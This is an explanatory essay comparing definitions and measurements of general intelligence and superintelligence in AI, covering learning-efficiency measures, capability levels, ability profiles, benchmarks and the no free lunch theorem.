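In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that AI models were like the first student, but with even more practice.

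Sutskever compared superintelligence to a superintelligent 15-year-old, a keen and excellent student who doesn't know very much yet. It would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error in each job. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. He added that if AGI means something that can already do everything, a human being isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

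This learner would not meet Bostrom's definition on its first day, because it would be worse at surgery than an experienced surgeon. But it might meet the definition soon afterward. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could take different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. The model could then become able to do every job in the economy, even if it never improved its own learning method.

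Goldfeder and colleagues also put learning first. They propose that AI research aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they don't call such a system general, and they reject his advice to measure progress against human intelligence. A program that improves by playing against itself, for instance, can pass human level without imitating a person.

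Their measure also makes no deduction for priors, so Veteran beats Novice by learning faster. This fits their hope that systems will absorb a broad stock of general knowledge from unlabelled data and then use it to adapt quickly. Chollet's formula would penalise whatever part of that knowledge was relevant to the new task. A company that needs a new job done by Friday should probably prefer the speed measure, but a researcher who wants to know which of two learning methods is better needs to remove the head start that prior knowledge gives.

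Goldfeder and colleagues argue that learning is easier to measure than performance, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills, whereas the speed of adaptation gives a clear metric. But this doesn't seem to make learning easier to measure, since the speed of adaptation also varies from task to task. A tester has to sample many tasks either way, and a sample can estimate either average performance or average speed. Chollet gives a better reason for testing learning, which is that developers can prepare a system for any task they know about.

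### Dividing results by resources

Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation, where *optimisation* means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he suggests ranking all possible outcomes by preference and counting how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If there are a million outcomes and only 1,000 are at least as good, the agent's result is in the top thousandth. That is about ten bits of optimisation, because halving the set of outcomes ten times leaves roughly a thousandth of it.

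This measures how powerful an agent is. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, its intelligence is that power divided by the resources it needed, or by the optimisation that went into making it. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated the resources a machine uses as achievements.

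By Yudkowsky's standard, which divides optimization power by the resources used, evolution is powerful but extremely stupid. It works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it had to run millions of real experiments to do so, while an engineer can rule out most bad designs by thinking about them.

Yudkowsky's definition, unlike Chollet's, doesn't mention learning. A machine with good general methods built in could score well without ever changing, although it would be hard to cover many domains that way. The resources used to make the system play a similar role to Chollet's priors. Yudkowsky also counts computing power as a resource, which Chollet's formula does not.

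The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation by resources makes little sense, and suggested studying how results change as each input changes. Random guessing shows the problem. An agent that tries two random options and keeps the better one gets about one bit of optimisation, or half a bit per try. If it tries 1,024 options and keeps the best, it gets about ten bits, or a hundredth of a bit per try. The ratio makes the agent look about fifty times less intelligent in the second case, although it uses the same method.

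A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic definition of intelligence*, raised a different problem. Something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal, so what counts as a resource depends on what the agent wants. It makes sense to ask how efficiently someone ran an errand, because they can use the petrol they saved for something else. If we count everything they want together, there is nothing else to save the petrol for, so the question no longer makes sense.

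Both problems shrink if we compare only the resources two systems used to reach the same result on the same task. Chollet's pass mark allows this because it fixes the level of skill before we compare the learners.

### Knowing the routes or knowing the town

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways a machine could come to do many tasks. In the *task-based* approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a different appliance for each use of electricity. In the *generalisation-based* approach, a system draws on its experience of other tasks to handle new ones with little or no specific training. For example, developers trained GPT-2, an early language model, only to predict the next word in a text, but it also did well on several other language tasks.

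Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, as in driving. Running a company is harder to train for, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate a company along with everything in the world that affects it. People do the job by reusing skills they learned elsewhere, and Ngo thought machines would have to do the same.

Ngo treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary. If a Go program has only played against itself, a game against someone with a different style could count as the same task or as a new one. He still defined intelligence by performance, as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and saw generalisation as a way of meeting that definition.

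Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advise asking how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. They imagine two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, then separately memorises the routes to the grocery store and to work. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth will be better at driving everywhere else. Beth can also find a way around rush-hour traffic, and would have an advantage if asked to design another town's streets.

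Beth's advantage grows with the size of the town. Twenty places form 190 pairs, so Alice might have to memorise 190 routes to match what Beth can work out from one map. But Alice probably learns her first three routes before Beth finishes learning the map. A tester who stopped then and asked only about those three routes would conclude that Alice learns faster.

Learning speed can mislead if the test resembles the training too closely, which is why Chollet's formula includes generalisation difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a formula. They say that there is no mature theory of generality, and that they can't quantify challenges and environments in a way that would make their account precise.

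### What if there is nothing left to learn?

A system that already plays a game at the pass mark needs to learn nothing more to pass, so the game's difficulty for that system is zero, and so is its score. Chollet accepts that such a system would do badly on his measure. This looks like a serious fault, since mastering chess doesn't make a grandmaster less intelligent.

The natural reply is to give the grandmaster a different task. Her chess is a skill, and her intelligence would show in how quickly she learns Portuguese or plumbing. Aguilera Briones argues that definitions based on performance measure a different quantity from definitions based on skill acquisition. If so, a system could easily perform well but be slow to acquire new skills, or the reverse.

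This reply doesn't work for a mind that already knows how to do everything in the chosen range of tasks. It would have nothing left to learn, so it would score zero on every task, below a mouse that could slowly learn one of them. Yet it could easily be superintelligent by Good's definition or Bostrom's. The world keeps producing new tasks, so probably no mind could stay in this position in the long run, but a machine that already knew how to do nearly everything could do a great deal before it met a task it had to learn.

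Chollet's best defence is that he offers his definition as a guide for research on flexible AI, not as the one true definition. For that purpose, it is reasonable to ignore what a system can already do. Someone who wants to know what a machine could do tomorrow also needs a measure of performance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, reaches a similar position. One speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

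Chen argues that this definition also conflicts with everyday usage because it implies that people become less intelligent as they age. He cites research in which children have higher learning abilities than adults. Deducting priors makes the problem worse, because adults bring more relevant knowledge to most tasks.

The best reply is that psychologists already distinguish two kinds of intelligence. *Crystallised* intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and skills, and *fluid* intelligence is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A definition based on learning is mostly about the fluid kind. It wouldn't be absurd for fluid intelligence to peak earlier in life, but it would be confusing to call it "intelligence" without saying that the fluid kind is meant.

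Chen also points out that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would seem to make them far more intelligent than people. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by raw speed, but not to Chollet's formula. If a test covers only items on a list the system has seen, the system can pass using the list alone, so the generalisation difficulty is zero.

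### Priors, computing power and other things that are hard to count

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet also concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and stating those priors explicitly. For comparisons with people, he proposes a short list of what psychologists think humans know from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act to achieve goals, how to handle small numbers, and some basic geometry. He designed ARC, a set of puzzles, to require no other prior knowledge.

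This doesn't fully solve the problem for language models, which are trained on far more text than any person has read. A tester can't remove what a model learned from that text, but can write puzzles that are new to both the model and its developers. The training should then help less, though it is hard to say how much less.

It is also unclear where a language model's priors end and its experience begins. The text it read in pretraining counts as prior knowledge if the learner is the finished model, but as experience if the learner is the training method. The denominator should be roughly the same either way, since Chollet adds priors and experience together. But generalisation difficulty depends on what the learner has at the start, so the finished model will get a lower score than the method that produced it.

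Human priors are uncertain too. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever told Patel that this may be largely because evolution gave people such good vision. He didn't think evolution could explain why people are good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. Testing people on recent skills should therefore reduce the effect of inherited priors, but it won't eliminate that effect, because people can apply older abilities to new skills, such as using their sense of space to do geometry.

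The formula leaves out computing power. A program would score very well if it needed only one round of practice at a game but then spent a century of computer time working through every strategy consistent with what it saw. Chollet focused on information because he thought it was the most useful thing to measure in 2019, and he suggests adding terms for computation, time, energy or risk where they matter. In medicine, for example, a learner that needs few patients may be much better than one that needs little electricity.

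Chen criticises the learning definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's formula does not assume unlimited data, because it lowers a learner's score for each piece of relevant information the learner needs. The criticism is partly right about computing power, because a learner can use as much as it likes without lowering its score.

Chen also says that "learning" means different things for people and machines. People learn continuously from a changing world, while most AI systems learn in a training phase with a fixed objective. Chollet's set-up can describe both, because it allows feedback to be full, partial, delayed or absent. But the tester still has to choose what feedback to give, and a system that learns quickly from labelled answers may learn slowly without them.

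Whichever kind of learning they choose, testers can observe it only through performance. They score a learner at different points in its practice and infer what happened in between. Learning is still distinct from performance, just as acceleration is distinct from speed even though we can work it out from two speedometer readings. But inferring learning from scores can make the results hard to interpret. If a model's score on a game jumps from 20% to 80% after two examples, it may have learned the game from them, or the examples may have cued a game it had already learned. Changing the rules in ways that no existing game does would help testers distinguish these two cases.

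### Choosing the pass mark and the tasks

Learners also speed up and slow down. Chen imagines one student who learns quickly up to 90% and then slows, and another who starts slowly but learns faster than the first beyond 90%. He argues that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning.

Chollet's formula doesn't rely on this assumption, since it counts the total information that a learner needs to reach the pass mark. But which learner ranks higher can depend on the pass mark. Suppose every hour supplies the same amount of relevant information. Ana gains 10 points an hour up to 90% and half a point an hour after that, while Ben gains 5 points an hour throughout. If the pass mark is 80%, Ana needs 8 hours and Ben needs 16. If it is 100%, Ana needs 29 hours and Ben needs 20. Chollet describes the pass mark as subjective, and his definition gives no rule for setting it. The simplest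 remedy is to report results at several pass marks.

Chollet notes that a better course of training also makes a system show greater intelligence. A tester comparing two learners could give both the same lessons or give each the lessons that suit it best, and this choice might change which learner scores higher.

Someone also has to choose the tasks. Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". He chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the choice open. A definition based on learning therefore has the same difficulty as Legg and Hutter's measure, where the ranking of agents depends on the weights.

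One advantage of a learning test is that the tester can choose the tasks after the developers have finished. Chollet suggests training a system on one game, then having an independent judge invent variants of it. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to reach the pass mark at each variant and how different that variant was from the original. The judge's choice of variants would still affect the ranking, but the developers couldn't train the system on them in advance.

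## Is general intelligence the same thing as superhuman performance?

General intelligence doesn't require being especially good at anything, and a machine can be the best in the world at one thing without having it. Every combination of generality and superhuman performance already exists except a system that has both.

| | Below human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A simple chess program that loses to most people who play | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists |
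| Broad | A chimpanzee, or ChatGPT in 2023 | Nothing yet |

The chimpanzee counts as broad because it handles a far wider range of problems than a chess program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. In 2023, ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject, but it did worse at most tasks than a typical adult with the relevant skill. The last cell is empty because, according to Genewein and colleagues, current models are not yet general enough.

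### Could a broad mind be weaker than ours?

Humans are only one example of a highly general mind, so we can't tell from humans alone which of our features generality requires. Humans evolved from earlier primates in small steps, through a process that wasn't directed at producing a general mind. We therefore have specialised abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting other people, as well as whatever features generality requires.

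An engineer might leave some of those extras out. The resulting mind could learn an enormous variety of subjects, including ones its makers never thought of, and still be worse than us at most of them. It would be a new, weaker kind of general mind, unlike that of a person with a disability. If such a mind is possible, "AGI" and "human-level AI" shouldn't mean the same thing.

This argument shows that a mind might have breadth without human-level skill, not that this is usual. Perhaps whatever lets a mind learn many subjects also makes it good at them. The language models of 2023 are some evidence that breadth and skill can occur separately, but they weren't weak in quite the way the argument describes. They could recall more facts than any person but failed at fairly simple reasoning.

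### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out breadth and level in a larger table. Its examples of general systems date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
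| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later version renamed it. Deep Blue is only at level 4 even though it beat the world chess champion, perhaps because it won that match narrowly.

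The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for a test of written English excludes people who can't read it. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on *most* tasks. In September 2023, for example, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. How many tasks count as "most" is an open question, but they expect the figure to be very high and still below 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either.

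In this scheme, "AGI" describes breadth, and a second word gives the level. ChatGPT in 2023 was therefore an "Emerging AGI". Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "AGI" for level 2, so by their usage ChatGPT wasn't one. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is closest to level 4. The labels are easy to misread. Krakauer writes that the scheme rated the systems of the time as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level, but the scheme's table lists them in the general column.

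Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general. The objection seems right, because a system that masters fifty kinds of task is broader than one that masters five, even if neither can do most things.

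Breadth and level of performance are different properties, but measuring a system's breadth requires first choosing the level that counts as mastery. Suppose a system beats 99% of skilled adults at two tasks out of ten, 60% at five more, and 20% at the other three. It has mastered seven tasks if the standard is the 50th percentile, but only two if the standard is the 99th.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind followed up with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which replaces the single level with a profile of ten abilities. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each ability, the testers would report the percentage of people the AI outperformed.

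This changes the comparison group, because the sample includes people who lack the skill. An AI that writes Portuguese better than 90% of British adults might still write it worse than almost everyone who speaks it.

Few people beat the median person at all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven. A definition of "human-level" that requires a machine to reach the human median on all ten therefore sets a standard that most humans don't meet.

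### Does AI already have general intelligence?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. They think many people deny this because they confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. In the university's account of the article, Johnson reports Chen's conclusion that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

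They test each requirement by asking whether we would demand it of a person. They don't require perfection, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality. They don't require mastery of everything either, because nobody can do every cognitive task. No human can control eight arms independently, for example, but an octopus can. A general mind needn't work the way ours does, since the human brain is only one possible design. It also doesn't need a body that moves. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

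Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases too. The four authors also reject speed, efficiency and profitability as requirements for general intelligence, because these may result from it but don't define it. They think commercial interests have led people to ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which we don't ask of individuals.

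For positive evidence, they use three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. For the first, another San Diego group had found in March 2025 that judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Morris and colleagues give such results little weight because a Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. Reaching the expert tier is better evidence, and AI has since produced mathematical breakthroughs that arguably belong in the third tier. But a mathematical breakthrough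 raises a system's level in one domain without increasing its breadth.

One published reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), accepts that the best systems can do many clever things across more than one kind of problem, but objects that the four authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because many readers take AGI to mean a machine that could do more or less any job. Someone could accept that language models have general intelligence in the sense that people do and still deny that such a machine exists.

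Morris and colleagues had already answered a similar claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were AGIs because generality is what matters and the models could handle many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but added that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet general enough. Chen and his co-authors partly meet this objection by requiring strong performance within each domain as well as a range of domains.

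Comparing machines with individual people seems fair, and it rules out most of the requirements they reject. It is less helpful on learning. Nobody learns instantly, but nearly everyone can remember next week what a colleague explained today, so expecting the same of a machine doesn't require superhuman ability. But some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories yet still reason and converse well, and we don't usually say that they lack general intelligence. Their loss would count heavily under a definition based on learning, but under one based on performance it would count only insofar as it affected what they could do.

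### Scoring ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a different verdict in *A Definition of AGI* by testing memory directly. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they test ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

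| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model scored any points on the tests of long-term memory storage, which measure whether a system can retain new information. For example, a tester might ask the system to recall an address from earlier in the day, describe the conflict in a film from last weekend, or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

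Hendrycks and colleagues say that users get round this by putting a lot of text, such as all the code for a project, into the model's working memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. This workaround is expensive, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

One other item tests learning. The system has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and is told only whether each choice was right. The item is worth one point, which GPT-5 didn't get. So only 11 of the 100 points depend directly on learning something new during the test, and a machine that could learn nothing could in principle score 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside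 the total.

They also say that anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time, so two graders might disagree. As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero for memory therefore describes models from 2023 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The score can't measure superhuman ability, because each ability is capped at ten points. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics by handling subjects up to calculus, and a machine that proves famous conjectures would get the same ten. The cap suits the score's purpose, which is to measure how much of an educated adult's range a machine covers. But GPT-5 was far better than most educated adults at some things and had no measurable ability at others, so its total of 57% doesn't mean it was about half as capable as one.

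### Strange intelligence

Adding may not be the right way to combine the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, which suggests scoring a system by its weakest ability. GPT-5 would then score zero. Multiplying the ten scores would also give zero, while their median is 50%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for combining abilities into one number is arbitrary, because there will be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them up and weight them.

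They criticize the idea that AI will progress along a single scale from narrow AI, through human-level AGI, to superintelligence. They think it treats the human pattern of abilities as the natural one. People learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, and their working memory is tiny. Seeing the position of every object in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet few people would consider it the same ability as solving verbal puzzles.

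The philosopher Susan Schneider describes *savant systems*, AIs that exceed humans in some abilities and fall well below them in others. She distinguishes these from "strict AGI", which would be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot that reads thousands of times faster than a person but can't count reliably would have to count better and read more slowly to become a strict AGI. Nobody has a reason to make it read more slowly, so Schneider thinks AI may never pass through a humanlike stage. People waiting for that stage as a warning that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

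Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern, sometimes even within one domain. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by altering the picture in ways no person would notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, which counts against critics who take these errors to show that the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions too, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

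Neither one bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence. In people, IQ scores may correlate with a wider set of abilities, but that is no reason to assume the same of a machine, which may have achieved its score differently.

The argument works well against ranking minds that are each better at different things, but it is weaker against the idea of superintelligence. If one mind is better than another in every domain, it will rank higher whatever positive weights we choose, so we don't need a common scale to compare them. Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions, and counting them requires a somewhat arbitrary decision about where one domain ends and the next begins. But a machine with only a few trivial exceptions would meet the definition under almost any division.

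### Hard theorems and easy pictures

Recent results fit the idea of strange intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list several AI achievements in 2026, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. This was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage.

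In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. Given several tries, the 18 models they tested could solve nearly all of them. But the models were often inconsistent when the same question was repeated or slightly changed, mostly in basic visual perception.

Some inconsistency is expected by chance. The questions come in 136 families of four, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right would get all four in a family right only about 89% of the time. Extra thinking time gave only limited help with visual perception, which suggests that the mistakes there don't come from a shortage of general reasoning, since more thinking should have eased that.

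There are two reasons to be cautious about the contrast with the theorems. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its results are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The exam also tested individual models, whereas large teams of AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) confirmed that people could easily answer its 2,876 visual questions before testing the models, so it did not select questions because models failed them. The models still showed consistent weaknesses on these questions, which range from reading text in images to tracking objects. The visual weakness therefore seems real, though on the Google exam the problem was mostly reliability, since the models could solve nearly every question at least some of the time.

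### Can one number still be useful?

An uneven profile can still have a useful average if systems that are better at one thing are usually better at others. The research group Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number for each model. The method assigns each model a single overall capability and each test a difficulty, and predicts the model's score from the gap between them. Models that took different tests can then be placed on the same scale, provided that other models' results link the tests. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolating AI progress.

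On this index, the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) scored 151, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 155. Differences between neighbouring models are less certain, since the plausible ranges for Gemini 3 Flash (146 to 158) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (153 to 163) overlap.

The index doesn't prove that AI abilities are correlated, because a method that assumes a single capability will produce a single number from any data. Better evidence comes from *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which estimated eight abilities separately for each of several AI systems. The profiles had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in their overall level. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in most systems, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were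 among the weakest. The profiles may be similar partly because developers train similar designs on similar data, in which case a new kind of system could have a different profile.

Even if the pattern holds, it only justifies comparing AI systems with one another. Suppose one AI scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for vision, a newer one scores 95 and 50, and a person scores 30 and 95. The newer AI beats the older one whatever weights we choose. With equal weights, the person averages 62.5, below both AIs. If vision counts twice as much as mathematics, the person averages about 73 and beats both. We can therefore use a single score to rank this year's AI above last year's, but whether either has reached human level depends on the weights.

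## Can any mind be good at everything?

No mind can do well at every possible problem. But people care about only a tiny, unusually orderly share of those problems, so a mind might still be good at nearly all the ones they care about.

### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose three plots of land lie in a row, and each either contains gold or doesn't. A prospector has time to dig up two of them. Prospectors A and B both start with the plot on the left. If A finds gold there, she digs next door, and if she finds nothing, she tries the far plot. B does the opposite. There are eight ways the gold could be arranged:

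| Plots with gold | Plots where A finds gold | Plots where B finds gold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 2 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Over all eight arrangements, the two prospectors do equally well, although A's method sounds more sensible. Each averages one find per arrangement, as would someone who chose plots by tossing a coin. Whatever the left-hand plot contains, the middle plot has gold in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does the right-hand plot, so the first dig gives no information about where to dig next.

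Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible search problem. The proof covers problems with a finite number of places to look and a finite number of values to find there, and methods that never look in the same place twice. For example, averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point would do just as well by walking downhill as by walking uphill.

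A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner gets 50% of the yes/no questions it hasn't yet seen right when its score is averaged over every possible set of correct answers. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They argue that no single method is best for every problem, so nobody could build a system that meets such a definition.

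### Why the real world is easier

Suppose gold comes in seams, so the middle plot always matches at least one of its neighbours. This rules out gold only in the middle and gold only on the left and right. Across the six remaining arrangements, A finds gold seven times and B five times. If the two excluded arrangements were the only possible ones, B would find gold three times and A once.

The theorem therefore shows that a method has to suit the problems it is used on, which is how Wolpert and Macready interpret it. It doesn't favour specialists over generalists, because averaged over all possible problems, a chess program and a broad learner both do only as well as guessing.

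Most possible problems have no pattern to find. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be compressed into a program at least 20 bits shorter. Real data, by contrast, usually compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one kind of learner could handle unrelated subjects. They trained neural networks designed for recognising pictures on tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged to look like images. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, but the networks still learned to predict the answers, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly they would do on new cases. Language models favoured simple sequences of numbers even before training. A learner that prefers simple patterns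 can therefore do well in many domains, because simple patterns are common in all of them.

The theorem's defenders can reply that later versions average over far fewer problems. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) describes one that applies to any collection of problems that includes every shuffled version of each problem in it. If the collection includes a map of a mountain range, for instance, it must also include every map we could make by cutting the first into tiny squares and rearranging them. Almost all of those maps would look like noise, and nobody needs to find the highest point on them. McDermott concludes that ordinary search methods may already be specialised for problems with structure, and so don't need to be specialised again for each domain.

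Wolpert thinks this kind of reply is too quick. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) emphasises that the theorems don't apply only when all problems are equally likely. Loosely speaking, as many ways of weighting the problems favour one method as favour its rival. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of researchers, who often test several methods on data they have held back and keep the one that does best. Keeping the *worst* would work just as well unless we assume something about which problems are likely, and Wolpert says that nobody has ever stated this assumption formally.

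Mathematics alone can't prove that the world has patterns or that they will continue. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. But specialists rely on the same assumption, as does anyone who expects tomorrow's bread to be as nourishing as today's. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd, in any real situation, to assume instead that random data are just as likely as structured data. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that human intelligence works in our world, so no theorem of this kind can rule out a machine that works at least as well.

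### Would specialists still win?

Goldfeder and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on averaging over all problems. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, each task gets almost nothing, and a rival that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another. They therefore expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry folding to be worse at predicting protein folding than a specialist.

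But a mind that can learn doesn't have to divide its effort in advance. It can wait to see which tasks come up and work on those. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, relies on this.

A larger system can also contain the specialists. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, suggests combining specialised algorithms into one large algorithm and giving it more resources. The specialists' lead would eventually shrink, because accuracy at a task like arithmetic can't exceed 100%. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, says that an AI that could choose among many algorithms would escape the no free lunch theorem. That isn't quite right, because a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so it does no better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. But choosing works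 well on real problems. Goldblum and colleagues found that testing many learning methods and keeping the best reduced accuracy only slightly, and the benefits soon made up for the loss.

Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right that the best system of a given size for predicting protein shapes will be a specialist. This matters to a company deciding what to build, but less to the question of whether superintelligence is possible, because most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people. A general system could be slightly worse than AlphaFold at this and still be far better than any biochemist.

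### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems are hard even though they are easy to state and people want to solve them. One is reversing a secure *hash function*, which scrambles any data into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Many websites store these strings instead of passwords. Scrambling takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a way to work backwards that is much better than guessing. There are 2^256 possible 256-bit strings, or about 10^77, so finding an input that produces a particular one would take around 10^77 guesses.

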